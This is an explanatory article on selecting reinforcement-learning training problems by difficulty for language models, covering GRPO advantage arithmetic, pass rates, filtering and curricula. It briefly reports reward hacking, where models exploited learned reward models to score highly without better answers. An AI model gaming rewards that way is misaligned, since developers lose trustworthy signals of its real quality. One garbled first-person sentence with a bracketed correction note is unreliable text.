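# Choosing training problems by difficulty in reinforcement learning for language models, and the move into software and science

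## What does it mean to choose training problems by difficulty?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, something scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it to improve reasoning. They give the model a problem with a checkable answer, let it try several times, and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the successful attempts more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. RLVR scores answers with a checking function, whereas earlier practice used a second model trained to predict which answers people would prefer.

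Choosing training problems by difficulty means estimating how likely the model is to solve each problem and using that estimate to decide which ones it trains on. Difficulty matters because the model learns from the contrast between successful and failed attempts, so it learns almost nothing from a problem it always or never solves. Developers have to keep revisiting the choice, since a problem that is out of reach at the start of a training run may be routine by the end.

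### Tasks and environments

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and startups for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, define a task as a prompt that sets an objective, together with a grader that scores the result. The environment consists of the actions open to the model, such as running code or clicking buttons, and the files and software that determine what those actions do. In a bug-fixing task, for example, the model has to fix a failing test in a software project as it stood at a particular point in its history. The environment provides an operating system and editing tools, and the grader reruns the tests. Many mathematics problems need no environment because the model only has to write out an answer.

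People in the field use the words "environment" and "task" loosely. A simulated spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one. *Agent-Reflex* (2026), which trains models to use online tools, has 60 tasks per environment.

Raw material from the internet usually lacks some of these parts. *AREX-2* (2026) gives the example of a code repository, which contains code, data and a way to measure performance, but no task. A programming-contest problem has a statement and tests, but no environment where a model can try things out. In that project, a "teacher" model supplies the missing parts. For a contest problem, the statement becomes the task, a sandbox with a compiler and sample cases becomes the environment, and the contest's hidden tests produce the score.

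### One training step

The Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) gave figures for the loop in its report on the reasoning model R1. At each training step, a version called R1-Zero wrote 16 complete attempts, or rollouts, at each of 32 questions, for a total of 512 rollouts. The sampling was random enough for the attempts to differ.

A verifier then scored each rollout. For mathematics, it compared the model's final answer with the known answer. The model had to put its answer in a specified place, such as a box, so the verifier could find it. For programming contests, a compiler ran the model's code against test cases. DeepSeek also rewarded rollouts for keeping to the required format. It avoided learned reward models for these questions because it had seen models exploit them to get high scores without giving better answers, which is known as reward hacking.

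The 16 rollouts on one question form a group. The algorithm uses their scores to compute each rollout's advantage, which measures how far its score is above or below the group's average. The weight update raises the probability of the tokens (words or fragments of words) in above-average rollouts and lowers the probability of those in below-average ones. A cap limits how much any one update can change these probabilities, and a penalty discourages large departures from a reference copy of the model. The next step starts from the updated model.

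DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. Over the run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Runs of this length are no longer unusual. Microsoft AI (2026), for example, designed the training of its MAI-Thinking-1 model so that the model would keep improving over many thousands of steps.

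### The advantage calculation

DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from an earlier paper by the company, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The standard algorithm before it, PPO, trains an additional network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict what score to expect, and measures each rollout against the prediction. GRPO drops the additional network and uses the group's own average as the yardstick:

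advantage = (rollout's score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two succeed. The verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the mean score is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are, is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58. As in any group, the advantages sum to zero. In *DeepSeekMath*'s basic version, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces any unproductive steps in a correct attempt.

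The same arithmetic for other results:

| Correct out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none correct | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none wrong |

If all eight answers are correct, every score equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The same happens if all eight are wrong. The formula then divides zero by zero, so implementations such as the one in *AgentMath* (2025) add a small constant to the denominator to make the result 0. The group contributes no information about how to solve the problem, and it changes the weights only through the drift penalty, if the developer has kept it. The developer has still used compute to generate and check all eight rollouts.

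Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages in nearly uniform groups, because their standard deviation is small. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out this side effect, and the rows for one and seven correct show it. A single success in eight attempts gets a larger advantage than each success does when four attempts succeed. How much the model learns overall from a problem at each success rate is a separate calculation, covered in the next section.

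All-or-nothing scoring often gives every answer to a problem the same score, so the model can't learn by comparing them. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per question and scored them with a learned reward model, which can give two wrong answers different marks. Pass/fail verifiers are harder to fool but produce many more ties. *AREX-2* gives partial credit on contest programs, scoring them by the fraction of tests they pass wherever the contest allows it. Eight programs that all fall short can still get different scores, and the model can learn from the better ones.

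### Difficulty for which model, and when

The usual measure of difficulty in RLVR is the pass rate, the share of a model's rollouts on a task that succeed. Two successes in eight rollouts is a pass rate of 25%. This is an estimate of the model's true success rate, and it is rough when there are few rollouts. A model with a true success rate of 5% on a problem will fail all eight attempts about two times in three, so eight failures don't show that the model can't solve it.

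A pass rate also depends on the model and its stage of training. A small model may solve a problem 0% of the time and a large one 100%, or one model may go from 0% to 100% during a run. How hard people find a problem is a different measure, and it matches pass rates less well than one might expect. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 models with real students on medical licensing questions, reading tests and the SAT. It estimated each question's difficulty for the models from which of them answered correctly. Questions that students found hard were often trivial for the models. Asking models to predict how hard students would find a question worked somewhat better, but still poorly, with an average rank correlation of 0.28, where 1 would mean identical ordering and 0 no relation. Larger models were not reliably better at predicting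 this.

Some of that gap may come from the choice of tests, since strong models get most SAT questions right, leaving few errors to rank the questions by. But word puzzles show a similar gap. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used New York Times Spelling Bee puzzles with 10,000 human solvers each and found correlations of only 0.28 to 0.42 between human difficulty and the rate at which models missed words.

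Li and colleagues also tested whether a developer could skip the counting and ask the model which problems are hard for it. When the models predicted their own failures, their accuracy was close to guessing.

One result seems to favour human labels. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes, simple predictors that read a quantity off a network's internal activity, on 60 models. The probes recovered human-based difficulty ratings for competition mathematics with correlations up to 0.88, compared with at most 0.58 for ratings based on other language models' success at school word problems. During GRPO training of a small model, the probe for human ratings grew more accurate while the probe for model-based ratings got worse. The researchers conclude that difficulty estimates derived from model performance become misaligned as models improve.

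I would not read this as a case against pass rates, and the first-person plural of the field should not either.

 

[Correction: please delete the paragraph just above, which slipped into the first person and ends in a garbled clause. The text continues here.]

The model-based ratings came from a public leaderboard of other models and were frozen before training began. The experiment therefore shows that old scores from other models are a poor guide to a model that is changing, which is a reason to measure difficulty again during the run. It isn't evidence against pass rates in general. The two sets of ratings also cover different problems, so the effect of the label source can't be separated from the effect of the kind of question.

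In practice, developers estimate difficulty from whatever information they have. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) sorted some puzzles by visible features, such as how many numbers an arithmetic puzzle contains. When there was no such feature, they had the model answer each question 20 times and sorted the questions by how often it was wrong.

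### Three separate decisions

"Choosing problems" covers three decisions that discussions often run together.

One use of difficulty is to decide which tasks enter the training pool. For their GRPO run, Lugoloobi and Russell started with 12,000 problems from a mathematics dataset and dropped those that human annotators had rated easiest, which left 8,890.

Another choice is which tasks from the pool the model attempts at each step. The default is to draw them at random, and any other rule is a curriculum. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* that order can matter. They trained a model on arithmetic puzzles in a deliberately bad order, from hard to easy, and it did much worse on the test than a model trained on the same puzzles in random order. Designing a curriculum that beats random order is harder, and a later section assesses the attempts.

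The remaining decision is how to mix domains such as mathematics, code and general conversation, and difficulty is only one consideration. In the second reinforcement learning stage for R1, for example, DeepSeek added general instruction data and preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training on those rewards could lead to reward hacking.

### From curriculum learning to agents

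The idea of ordering lessons for a machine is much older than today's language models. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) traces it to Jeffrey Elman's 1993 work on teaching a network simple grammar, and to animal trainers' practice of "shaping" behaviour in small steps. In one experiment, a network learned to classify rectangles, ellipses and triangles. It did best when it spent the first half of its training time on squares, circles and equilateral triangles. A network trained on both sets mixed together did worse, so the extra examples alone did not explain the gain. In another experiment, a language model started with the 5,000 most common words and added 5,000 more on each pass through Wikipedia, which gave a small but statistically significant benefit.

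The paper's formal definition of a curriculum requires that the weight on each example never decrease, so training ends on the full range of examples, including easy ones. RLVR developers, by contrast, often discard problems the model has mastered. But the paper's closing discussion comes close to the modern approach, suggesting that a learner should concentrate on examples near the "frontier of the learner's knowledge and abilities".

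*Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (Graves et al., 2017) used measures of learning progress to choose training material, which in some cases halved training time. *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning* (Weinshall et al., 2018) nevertheless noted that curriculum learning was rarely used in practice, and asked how to rank examples without a human teacher. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) points out that curriculum learning depends entirely on measuring difficulty. RLVR makes difficulty easier to measure because every group of scored rollouts already gives a pass rate.

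The current wave of reinforcement learning for language models began in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1. Barber and Denain report that OpenAI trained it on mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that performance kept rising with more reinforcement learning. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 report published a working recipe. DeepSeek had not yet applied the method extensively to software engineering, because checking each attempt took too long. In July 2025, Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) presented a coding agent, a model that works through a project by taking actions, trained with reinforcement learning alone on top of an existing open model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning for a commercial coding model. Barber and Denain's interviewees also reported fast growth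 in office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. Rollouts on software and office tasks can involve many actions and a slow check at the end, so a group that gives the model nothing to learn from wastes more time and computation than it did with short mathematics problems.

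## Why would problems a model sometimes solves teach it the most?

How much a problem contributes to a GRPO update depends on how often its group of rollouts contains both successes and failures, and on how far such a mixed group moves the model. In standard GRPO, both peak at a pass rate of 50%. This is the main argument for training on problems of medium difficulty, and most of it can be shown with short algebra. It is harder to show that a large update improves the model on other problems.

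### How often a group contains both outcomes

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent. All G rollouts in a group succeed with probability p^G, and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Whatever remains is the chance of a mixture:

chance of a mixed group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With two rollouts this reduces to 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of the reward. Variance is the average squared distance of a score from the mean. A success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so if successes occur with probability p, the mean is also p. Successes then lie 1 − p from the mean and failures lie p from it, which makes the variance p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², or p(1 − p).

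| Pass rate | Variance | Mixed, 8 rollouts | Mixed, 64 rollouts | Mixed, 128 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or 98% | 0.020 | 15% | 73% | 92% |
| 5% or 95% | 0.048 | 34% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.090 | 57% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 25% or 75% | 0.188 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 0.250 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In larger groups, the chance of getting both successes and failures depends less on the pass rate. With 64 rollouts, that chance is at least 99% for any pass rate from about 7% to 93%. So this calculation strongly supports avoiding problems the model almost always or almost never solves, but only weakly supports aiming for a 50% pass rate. With 128 rollouts per problem, a model can learn from tasks that look unsolvable with eight.

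Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to Big-Math, a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems. Each problem comes with a pass rate from 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. In groups of eight attempts, 44% of the problems would produce only right or only wrong answers, and in groups of 64, 17% still would. On 11.2% of the problems, all 64 recorded attempts had the same result. Larger groups could still help with some of these, because the model will fail a problem with a true pass rate of 1% 64 times in a row about half the time. Bay and Yearick are therefore too pessimistic in treating them as problems that no group size can help.

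### How far a mixed group moves the model

In a group of eight, a lone success gets an advantage of +2.65, while the four successes in an evenly split group get +1.00 each. Bay and Yearick add up the whole group to find the total.

Say k of the G rollouts are correct. The update averages, over all rollouts, each one's advantage multiplied by the change in the weights that would make that rollout more likely. Correct rollouts make up a share k/G of the group, and each has an advantage of (1 − k/G) ÷ σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Their combined weight is (k/G)(1 − k/G) ÷ σ. The top of that fraction is the variance, σ², so the combined weight is just σ. The wrong rollouts come to −σ by the same arithmetic. Hence:

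update = σ × (average direction of correct rollouts − average direction of wrong ones), with σ = √(k(G − k)) ÷ G

When one attempt in eight succeeds, σ is 0.33, and when four succeed, it is 0.5. The lone success has the largest weight of any single answer, but its group moves the model only about two-thirds as far as an evenly split group, assuming that right and wrong answers differ by a similar amount in both groups.

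Researchers disagree about whether to divide by σ. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the effect of this division a "question-level difficulty bias", because it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers score alike. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by σ, which makes the update proportional to σ² instead of σ. *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) instead divides by the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the scores from their mean. For pass/fail scores this equals 2σ², so dividing by it cancels the variance completely and gives every mixed group the same total weight.

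The table compares the weight on a group of eight under each rule, relative to an even split.

| Correct out of 8 | No division (Dr. GRPO) | Standard deviation (GRPO) | Mean absolute deviation (Faro and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 or 7 | 44% | 66% | 100% |
| 2 or 6 | 75% | 87% | 100% |
| 3 or 5 | 94% | 97% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

How strongly training favours problems with a 50% pass rate is thus partly a design choice. Under the rule Faro and colleagues use, a hard problem gets less weight only because its groups of rollouts seldom contain both successes and failures. They also rank problems by a score that favours rare successes. The score is 1 minus the success rate if any rollout succeeds, and 0 if none does. With eight rollouts, the expected score peaks at a pass rate of about 26%.

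Dividing by σ also changes what training maximises. With large groups, Dr. GRPO maximises the average pass rate across problems, whereas GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the pass rate on each problem. This function is steepest near 0 and 1, so a gain of one percentage point from a pass rate of 5% counts about 2.3 times as much as the same gain from 50%. That suits a developer who wants the model to start solving hard problems. But the function's slope is symmetric around 50%, so an improvement from 95% to 96% gets nearly the same extra weight, which is harder to justify.

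The effect of GRPO's division by the standard deviation depends on the group size. Using Big-Math's distribution of difficulties, Bay and Yearick calculate that with very large groups, problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% supply 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%. The difference is smaller because in most groups on such problems the answers are all right or all wrong, so the update is zero with or without the division. GRPO still raised the average pass rate on the hardest quarter of problems to 99% in that simulation, compared with 88% for Dr. GRPO. I would be cautious about applying this result to real training, because the simulation replaced the language model with one adjustable number per problem, so progress on one problem could not affect another.

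Small groups also give rare successes too little credit. If the true pass rate is 2%, a success should have an advantage of √(0.98 ÷ 0.02) = 7. In a group of eight it can't exceed 2.65, because one success puts the group's average at 12.5%. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that groups with both correct and incorrect answers understate the advantage of correct answers to hard problems, and that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error without removing it. Bay and Yearick find that GRPO needs 69 rollouts for a problem solved 5% of the time, compared with 11 for one solved 50% of the time, to produce 95% of the update it would make with a very large group.

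### From a large update to a better model

Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, use p(1 − p) as a score for choosing problems and call it "learnability", a term from earlier research on training agents in simulated environments. To justify this score, they start from the standard approximation that a small step along the gradient (the direction in which expected reward rises fastest) improves the reward by about the step size times the squared length of the gradient. They prove that this squared length can't exceed the learnability multiplied by a measure of how strongly the model's choice of words responds to changes in its weights. The proof assumes that certain quantities are uncorrelated from one token to the next.

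The theorem gives only an upper bound on improvement in one step. A problem with almost no learnability can't improve the model much, but a problem with the maximum score of 0.25 might not either. The theorem therefore doesn't establish Foster and colleagues' conclusion that prioritising learnability maximises expected improvement. In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation also removes learnability from the bound, so the bound no longer varies with the success rate. The actual update can still shrink as the success rate approaches 0 or 1, as the σ formula shows.

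A floor would be more useful, and Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, set out to derive one. They consider training with a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the initial model. For any β there is an ideal end point: take the initial model's probabilities, multiply those of all correct answers by e^(1/β), and rescale so that everything adds up to 1. They measure how far the initial model is from this ideal with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and conclude that

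distance to the ideal model ≥ p(1 − p) ÷ 2β²

The right-hand side is largest at a pass rate of 50%. The distance is zero at pass rates of 0% and 100%. At 0%, the initial model never produces a correct answer, so the multiplication has nothing to enlarge.

The derivation assumes a strong penalty, with 1/β much smaller than 1, and the inequality fails for a weak one. The exact distance is log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β. With β = 0.1 and a pass rate of 50%, it is about 4.3, well below the minimum of 12.5 that the inequality gives. At a pass rate of 10% it is about 6.7, close to its maximum. As the penalty weakens further, the distance peaks at even lower pass rates. Liu and colleagues drop the penalty, which means β = 0, where the formula is undefined.

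The theory supports choosing problems with a 50% pass rate only where the penalty is strong. Elsewhere it suggests that the model has the most to gain from problems it rarely solves. This doesn't contradict the arithmetic of groups, because distance to the ideal measures how much the model could change, not how quickly. A problem the model solves 2% of the time leaves a lot of room for improvement but provides very few successes to learn from. The filtering experiments by Bae and colleagues, in which keeping problems with pass rates between 30% and 70% gave the best average result, therefore have to be judged without support from the theory.

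### When a 50% pass rate means little

A pass rate can't distinguish partial skill from luck. Foster and colleagues give the example of asking a model whether a flipped coin shows heads or tails. The model is right half the time, so the question gets the highest possible learnability score even though there is nothing to learn. True-or-false questions have a milder version of this problem, because a model that knows nothing about the subject still passes half of them. The score also doesn't measure whether a problem is relevant to what the developer wants the model to do.

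Even a real skill may not carry over to new problems. When Foster and colleagues trained a small model on grade-school word problems, it reached nearly 95% accuracy on the training set but stayed below 60% on the test set. Prioritising learnable problems sped up the gains but left the ratio between training and test accuracy unchanged. They also took Oat-Zero-1.5B, which had already been through heavy reinforcement learning, and looked for problems in its original training data that it solved only sometimes. They found plenty, but training on them barely improved the model's test results. They could not tell whether it had run out of capacity, was overfitting, or was forgetting old problems as it learned new ones.

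Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DARE*, found something similar in a small mathematics model. They compared several ways of picking problems with an estimated failure rate of 50%. Most of these trained the model faster than random selection did, but final accuracy on a standard test was only slightly higher, at 67.9% to 69.8% compared with 67.4% for random selection. These results suggest that p(1 − p) is a better guide to training speed than to final accuracy.

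### Partial credit

These formulas all change if the verifier gives partial credit, because the pass rate then no longer determines the variance. The model can learn from groups in which no rollout fully solves the problem, but the signal is weaker in other groups. For scores between 0 and 1 with an average of m, the variance can't exceed m(1 − m), and only all-or-nothing scoring reaches that limit.

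Bae and colleagues extend their analysis to graded scores. When the scores follow a bell curve, their variance alone determines the distance to the ideal model. For other distributions, variance is the leading term, and corrections for skew and extreme values matter more as the drift penalty weakens. The upper bound that Foster and colleagues prove also applies to graded scores, but they have not tested learnability as a selection rule with such scores.

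GRPO's normalisation needs more care with graded scores, because it can turn a trivial difference in test results into a full-sized update. Suppose four rollouts score 0.50 and four score 0.51. The standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if four answers had been wrong and four right. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, the advantages would be −0.005 and +0.005.

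### Easy problems that make harder ones learnable

A problem's pass rate doesn't measure how training on it affects the model's performance on other problems. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed a case in which all the problems depend on one shared skill. They proved that a model trained on a fixed mixture of difficulties can then learn easy problems before hard ones without any schedule, which they call an implicit curriculum.

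In their setting, a problem consists of a starting state and a list of operations. The model has to apply the operations in order, and it earns a reward of 1 only if the final state is right. Longer lists are harder. The proof depends on some strong assumptions:

- The model is a one-layer transformer that can already carry out any single operation almost perfectly, and training leaves that ability untouched.
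- Training adjusts only the attention mechanism, which has to learn where in the prompt to find the next operation. At the start it attends to all of them equally.
- The operations belong to a large mathematical group in which applying them in the wrong order almost never gives the right answer, so lucky shortcuts are rare.
- Problems differ in difficulty only by length. The mixture contains each length equally often, and each length is a fixed multiple of the one before.

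A model must get every step right to solve a problem, so its pass rate is roughly the reliability of a single step raised to the power of the number of steps. For example, if each step is 70% reliable, the model solves 17% of 5-step problems, about 0.5% of 15-step problems and practically no 45-step problems. At 95% reliability, the figures are 77%, 46% and 10%. (In the full theoretical model, reliability also varies with length.) Short problems therefore provide nearly all of the early training signal. As training on them makes each step more reliable, the model starts to solve longer problems, which then provide signal too.

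Training on problems of several lengths works smoothly when each length is a moderate multiple of the previous one, because the model starts to solve the longer problems while it is still learning from the shorter ones. If the gaps are large, the model nearly masters one length long before it makes progress on the next, so its reward on the longer problems stays near zero for a long time and then rises abruptly. If an untrained model trains only on long problems, its initial gradient shrinks exponentially with their length.

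Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained real language models to multiply. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained only on pairs of 5-digit numbers, still had zero accuracy after 1,000 steps. When the training mixture covered every length from 3 to 9 digits, the model learned the lengths in order from shortest to longest. With only 3, 6 and 9 digits in the mixture, progress stalled between lengths, and accuracy on the 9-digit problems stayed at zero throughout.

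In the theory, short problems keep strengthening the shared skill after the model has nearly mastered them, when their own variance is close to zero, so p(1 − p) can understate a problem's value. The theory also weakens the case for an elaborate schedule. In a random mixture, problems that are too easy or too hard drop out of the update without being filtered, although the developer still spends compute on their rollouts. Avoiding large gaps in difficulty may matter more than the order in which the model sees the problems.

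Multiplication suits the theory unusually well because longer problems need more of the same steps. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that hard problems in other domains may require rare skills that the easier ones never exercise. A model could then master every easy problem and still be unable to solve the hard ones.

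## How does a training run find those problems, and does it beat a random mix?

The default method, drawing problems at random from the pool, is hard to beat. Researchers have tried filtering the pool beforehand, discarding uninformative groups during training, scheduling problems from easy to hard, and learning which kinds of problem to draw next. Many of these methods help a model improve in fewer training steps, but fewer produce a clearly better final model or reduce total computation, including the computation used to measure difficulty. The largest gains over random drawing came from a method that creates new problems during the run.

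### Filtering once, before training

The simplest method is to have a model attempt every problem several times before training and keep only those whose pass rate falls in a chosen range. Bae and colleagues tried this with a 3-billion-parameter model, keeping mathematics problems with pass rates between 20% and 80%. When they measured pass rates with the model they were about to train, the trained model averaged 26.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, the same as with no filter. When they used a larger model's pass rates, it averaged 28.4%.

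One possible reason the larger model's pass rates worked better is that the trained model's own starting pass rates soon go out of date as it improves. The larger model solved the training problems more often than the untrained model did, but less often than the fully trained one, so its pass rates resembled those of the model partway through the run. The 2.1-point difference could also be chance.

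*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) recommends selecting much harder problems. With a fixed budget of examples, training on those with the lowest success rates improved performance by up to 47%, while training on easy ones added little. This is compatible with the case for medium difficulty, because a problem that the model solves 10% of the time at the start may pass through the middle range during training, while the model may soon master one that starts at 50%. A filter applied only once has to allow for the model's improvement.

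But selecting the hardest problems fails if the model can rarely or never solve them. Parashar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model only on the hardest of the five levels in MATH, a set of competition problems. Its accuracy on that level fell from 8.2% to 3.7%. In their tests on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, the model solved none of the hard problems before this training. After training on hard problems alone, it solved no problems at any level.

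### Discarding uninformative groups during training

A run can instead check difficulty at every step, using the rollouts it has just generated. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, call their version dynamic sampling. It works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of problems and generate 16 rollouts on each.
2. Score the rollouts and discard every group in which all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong.
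3. Keep drawing problems until the batch is full of mixed groups.
4. Update the model on that batch.

Without step 3, the number of useful groups in each batch shrinks as the model masters more problems, and the updates become noisier.

Yu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model and tested it on the 2024 AIME. Plain GRPO reached 30%, four other changes to the algorithm raised this to 42%, and adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50%. Because they added dynamic sampling last, the experiment doesn't show how much it would help alone. The test also has only 30 problems. Averaging over 32 attempts at each problem makes the score for one model more precise, but doesn't account for variation between training runs.

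The experiments by Bae and colleagues isolate the effect of filtering, and also test narrower ranges.

| Groups kept | Average score on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| All (plain GRPO) | 26.3% |
| Mixed groups only | 27.3% |
| Pass rates of 10–90% | 28.4% |
| Pass rates of 20–80% | 29.8% |
| Pass rates of 30–70% | 30.1% |
| Pass rates of 40–60% | 29.9% |
| All except all-wrong groups | 24.9% |
| All except all-correct groups | 24.2% |

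With a 7-billion-parameter model, plain GRPO scored 39.6%, keeping only mixed groups 39.9%, and the 30–70% range 41.8%.

The last two rows of the table suggest that these scores are noisy. An all-wrong group teaches the model nothing about solving the problem, so replacing it with another group should do little harm. Yet the average fell by 1.4 points. Bae and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of balance between rewarding and penalising rollouts, but chance is at least as plausible, since they report only one score per setting. The steady rise in scores from the widest range to the narrower ones is better evidence than any single comparison.

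Dynamic sampling finds informative groups at the same rate per rollout as random drawing, because it generates the same mixture of groups. It then discards the groups whose rollouts all get the same reward and packs the rest into fewer, fuller batches, so any benefit has to come from steadier updates. Keeping only a narrower range of pass rates does change what the model learns from, but it discards even more groups.

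*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling neglects hard problems, because it discards groups without a success and hard problems rarely produce one. It proposes varying the number of rollouts by problem, so that hard problems get enough attempts to produce a success. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling required more computation without improving accuracy. However, it describes discarding individual answers instead of whole groups, which is a different procedure.

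### Easy-to-hard schedules

A fixed schedule needs no measurements during the run. E2H Reasoner, a method from Parashar and colleagues, sorts problems into four levels (trivial, easy, medium and hard) and gradually shifts the probability of drawing from each.

In the cosine version, the weight on level k, counting from 0 for the easiest of K levels, is

weight = α(K − 1 − k) + (1 − α)k, with α = ½(1 + cos(πt/T))

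where t is the current step and T is the length of the run. With four levels, the run starts by drawing 50% trivial, 33% easy, 17% medium and no hard problems. Halfway through, all four are equally likely, and by the end the starting proportions are reversed.

The Gaussian version centres a bell curve on a point x that moves from the easiest level to the hardest:

weight = exp(−(x − k)² ÷ 2σ²), with x = (t/T)^β × (K − 1)

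A small σ concentrates training on one level at a time. A small β moves the curve quickly past the easy levels. After a tenth of the run, the curve is between "easy" and "medium" with β = 0.25, but still between "trivial" and "easy" with β = 0.75.

The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on hard problems after training on all four levels. Countdown is a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

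| Schedule | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mix | 21.1% or 26.3%* | 18.1% | 46.3% |
| One level after another | 5.8% | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| Cosine | 0.0% | 15.8% | 47.6% |
| Gaussian, β = 0.25, σ = 0.75 | 32.9% | 18.9% | 47.9% |
| Gaussian, β = 0.5, σ = 0.5 | 10.5% | 41.0% | 48.7% |
| Gaussian, β = 0.75, σ = 0.25 | 2.0% | 17.1% | 46.7% |

*The paper gives both figures.

One Gaussian setting beats the random mix in all three columns, but only slightly on Countdown and MATH. The setting that more than doubles the score on Countdown falls well below the random mix on Blocksworld. The headline results use the best of the three settings for each task. This favours the method, because a developer would have to run all three to find the best one.

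Strict progression from one level to the next also caused forgetting. The model's accuracy on trivial Blocksworld problems was 46% after that schedule and 98% after a random mix. On trivial Countdown problems, it was 58% after strict progression and 96% after the random mix. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained in strict order solved every trivial Blocksworld problem and none of the others. Schedules that keep some easy problems in the mix are partly meant to prevent forgetting.

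A random mix can fail too. On hard MATH problems, the Llama model scored 24.1% before training and 22.0% after training on a random mix, compared with 32.3% after training with the Gaussian schedule.

Parashar and colleagues prove that a well-designed curriculum can need fewer samples than training directly on the final task. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) gives an exact condition for a saving in its setting: the combined difficulty of the stages must not exceed that of the final task, ignoring constant factors. Both proofs compare a curriculum with training on the final task alone, so they don't show that a curriculum beats a random mix, which already contains easier problems.

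*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) compared easy-to-hard schedules with uniform sampling on deductive reasoning puzzles and found that none gave a consistent gain. This held across datasets and models, and for both GRPO and training on example solutions. The differences between schedules were negligible compared with the effect of training itself.

It is also unclear whether schedules can make unsolvable problems solvable. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) set aside problems that earlier training had failed to teach, trained a model on the rest until it stopped improving, and then added them back. The model did no better on them than with ordinary training. By contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found that the share of training problems beyond the model's reach fell over successive rounds of a curriculum.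 The curriculum also improved success over many attempts per problem more consistently than ordinary RLVR did. The two results may concern different kinds of failure, since a model can fail a problem at first but learn the skills it needs from other problems.

### Learning which category to draw from

Self-Evolving Curriculum (SEC), the method of Chen and colleagues, adjusts its schedule to the model's progress. It treats the choice of problems as a multi-armed bandit, a standard puzzle about a gambler who must discover which of several slot machines pays best. Each arm is a category of problems, such as a difficulty level, and the payoff is an estimate of how much the model is learning from it. Payoffs change as the model improves, so the algorithm has to keep updating its estimates:

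1. Give every category a score Q of 0, so that all are equally likely at first.
2. Fill the batch by repeatedly drawing a category, with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), and then a random problem from it. A low "temperature" τ concentrates on the highest-scoring categories.
3. Generate rollouts, compute their advantages and update the model as usual.
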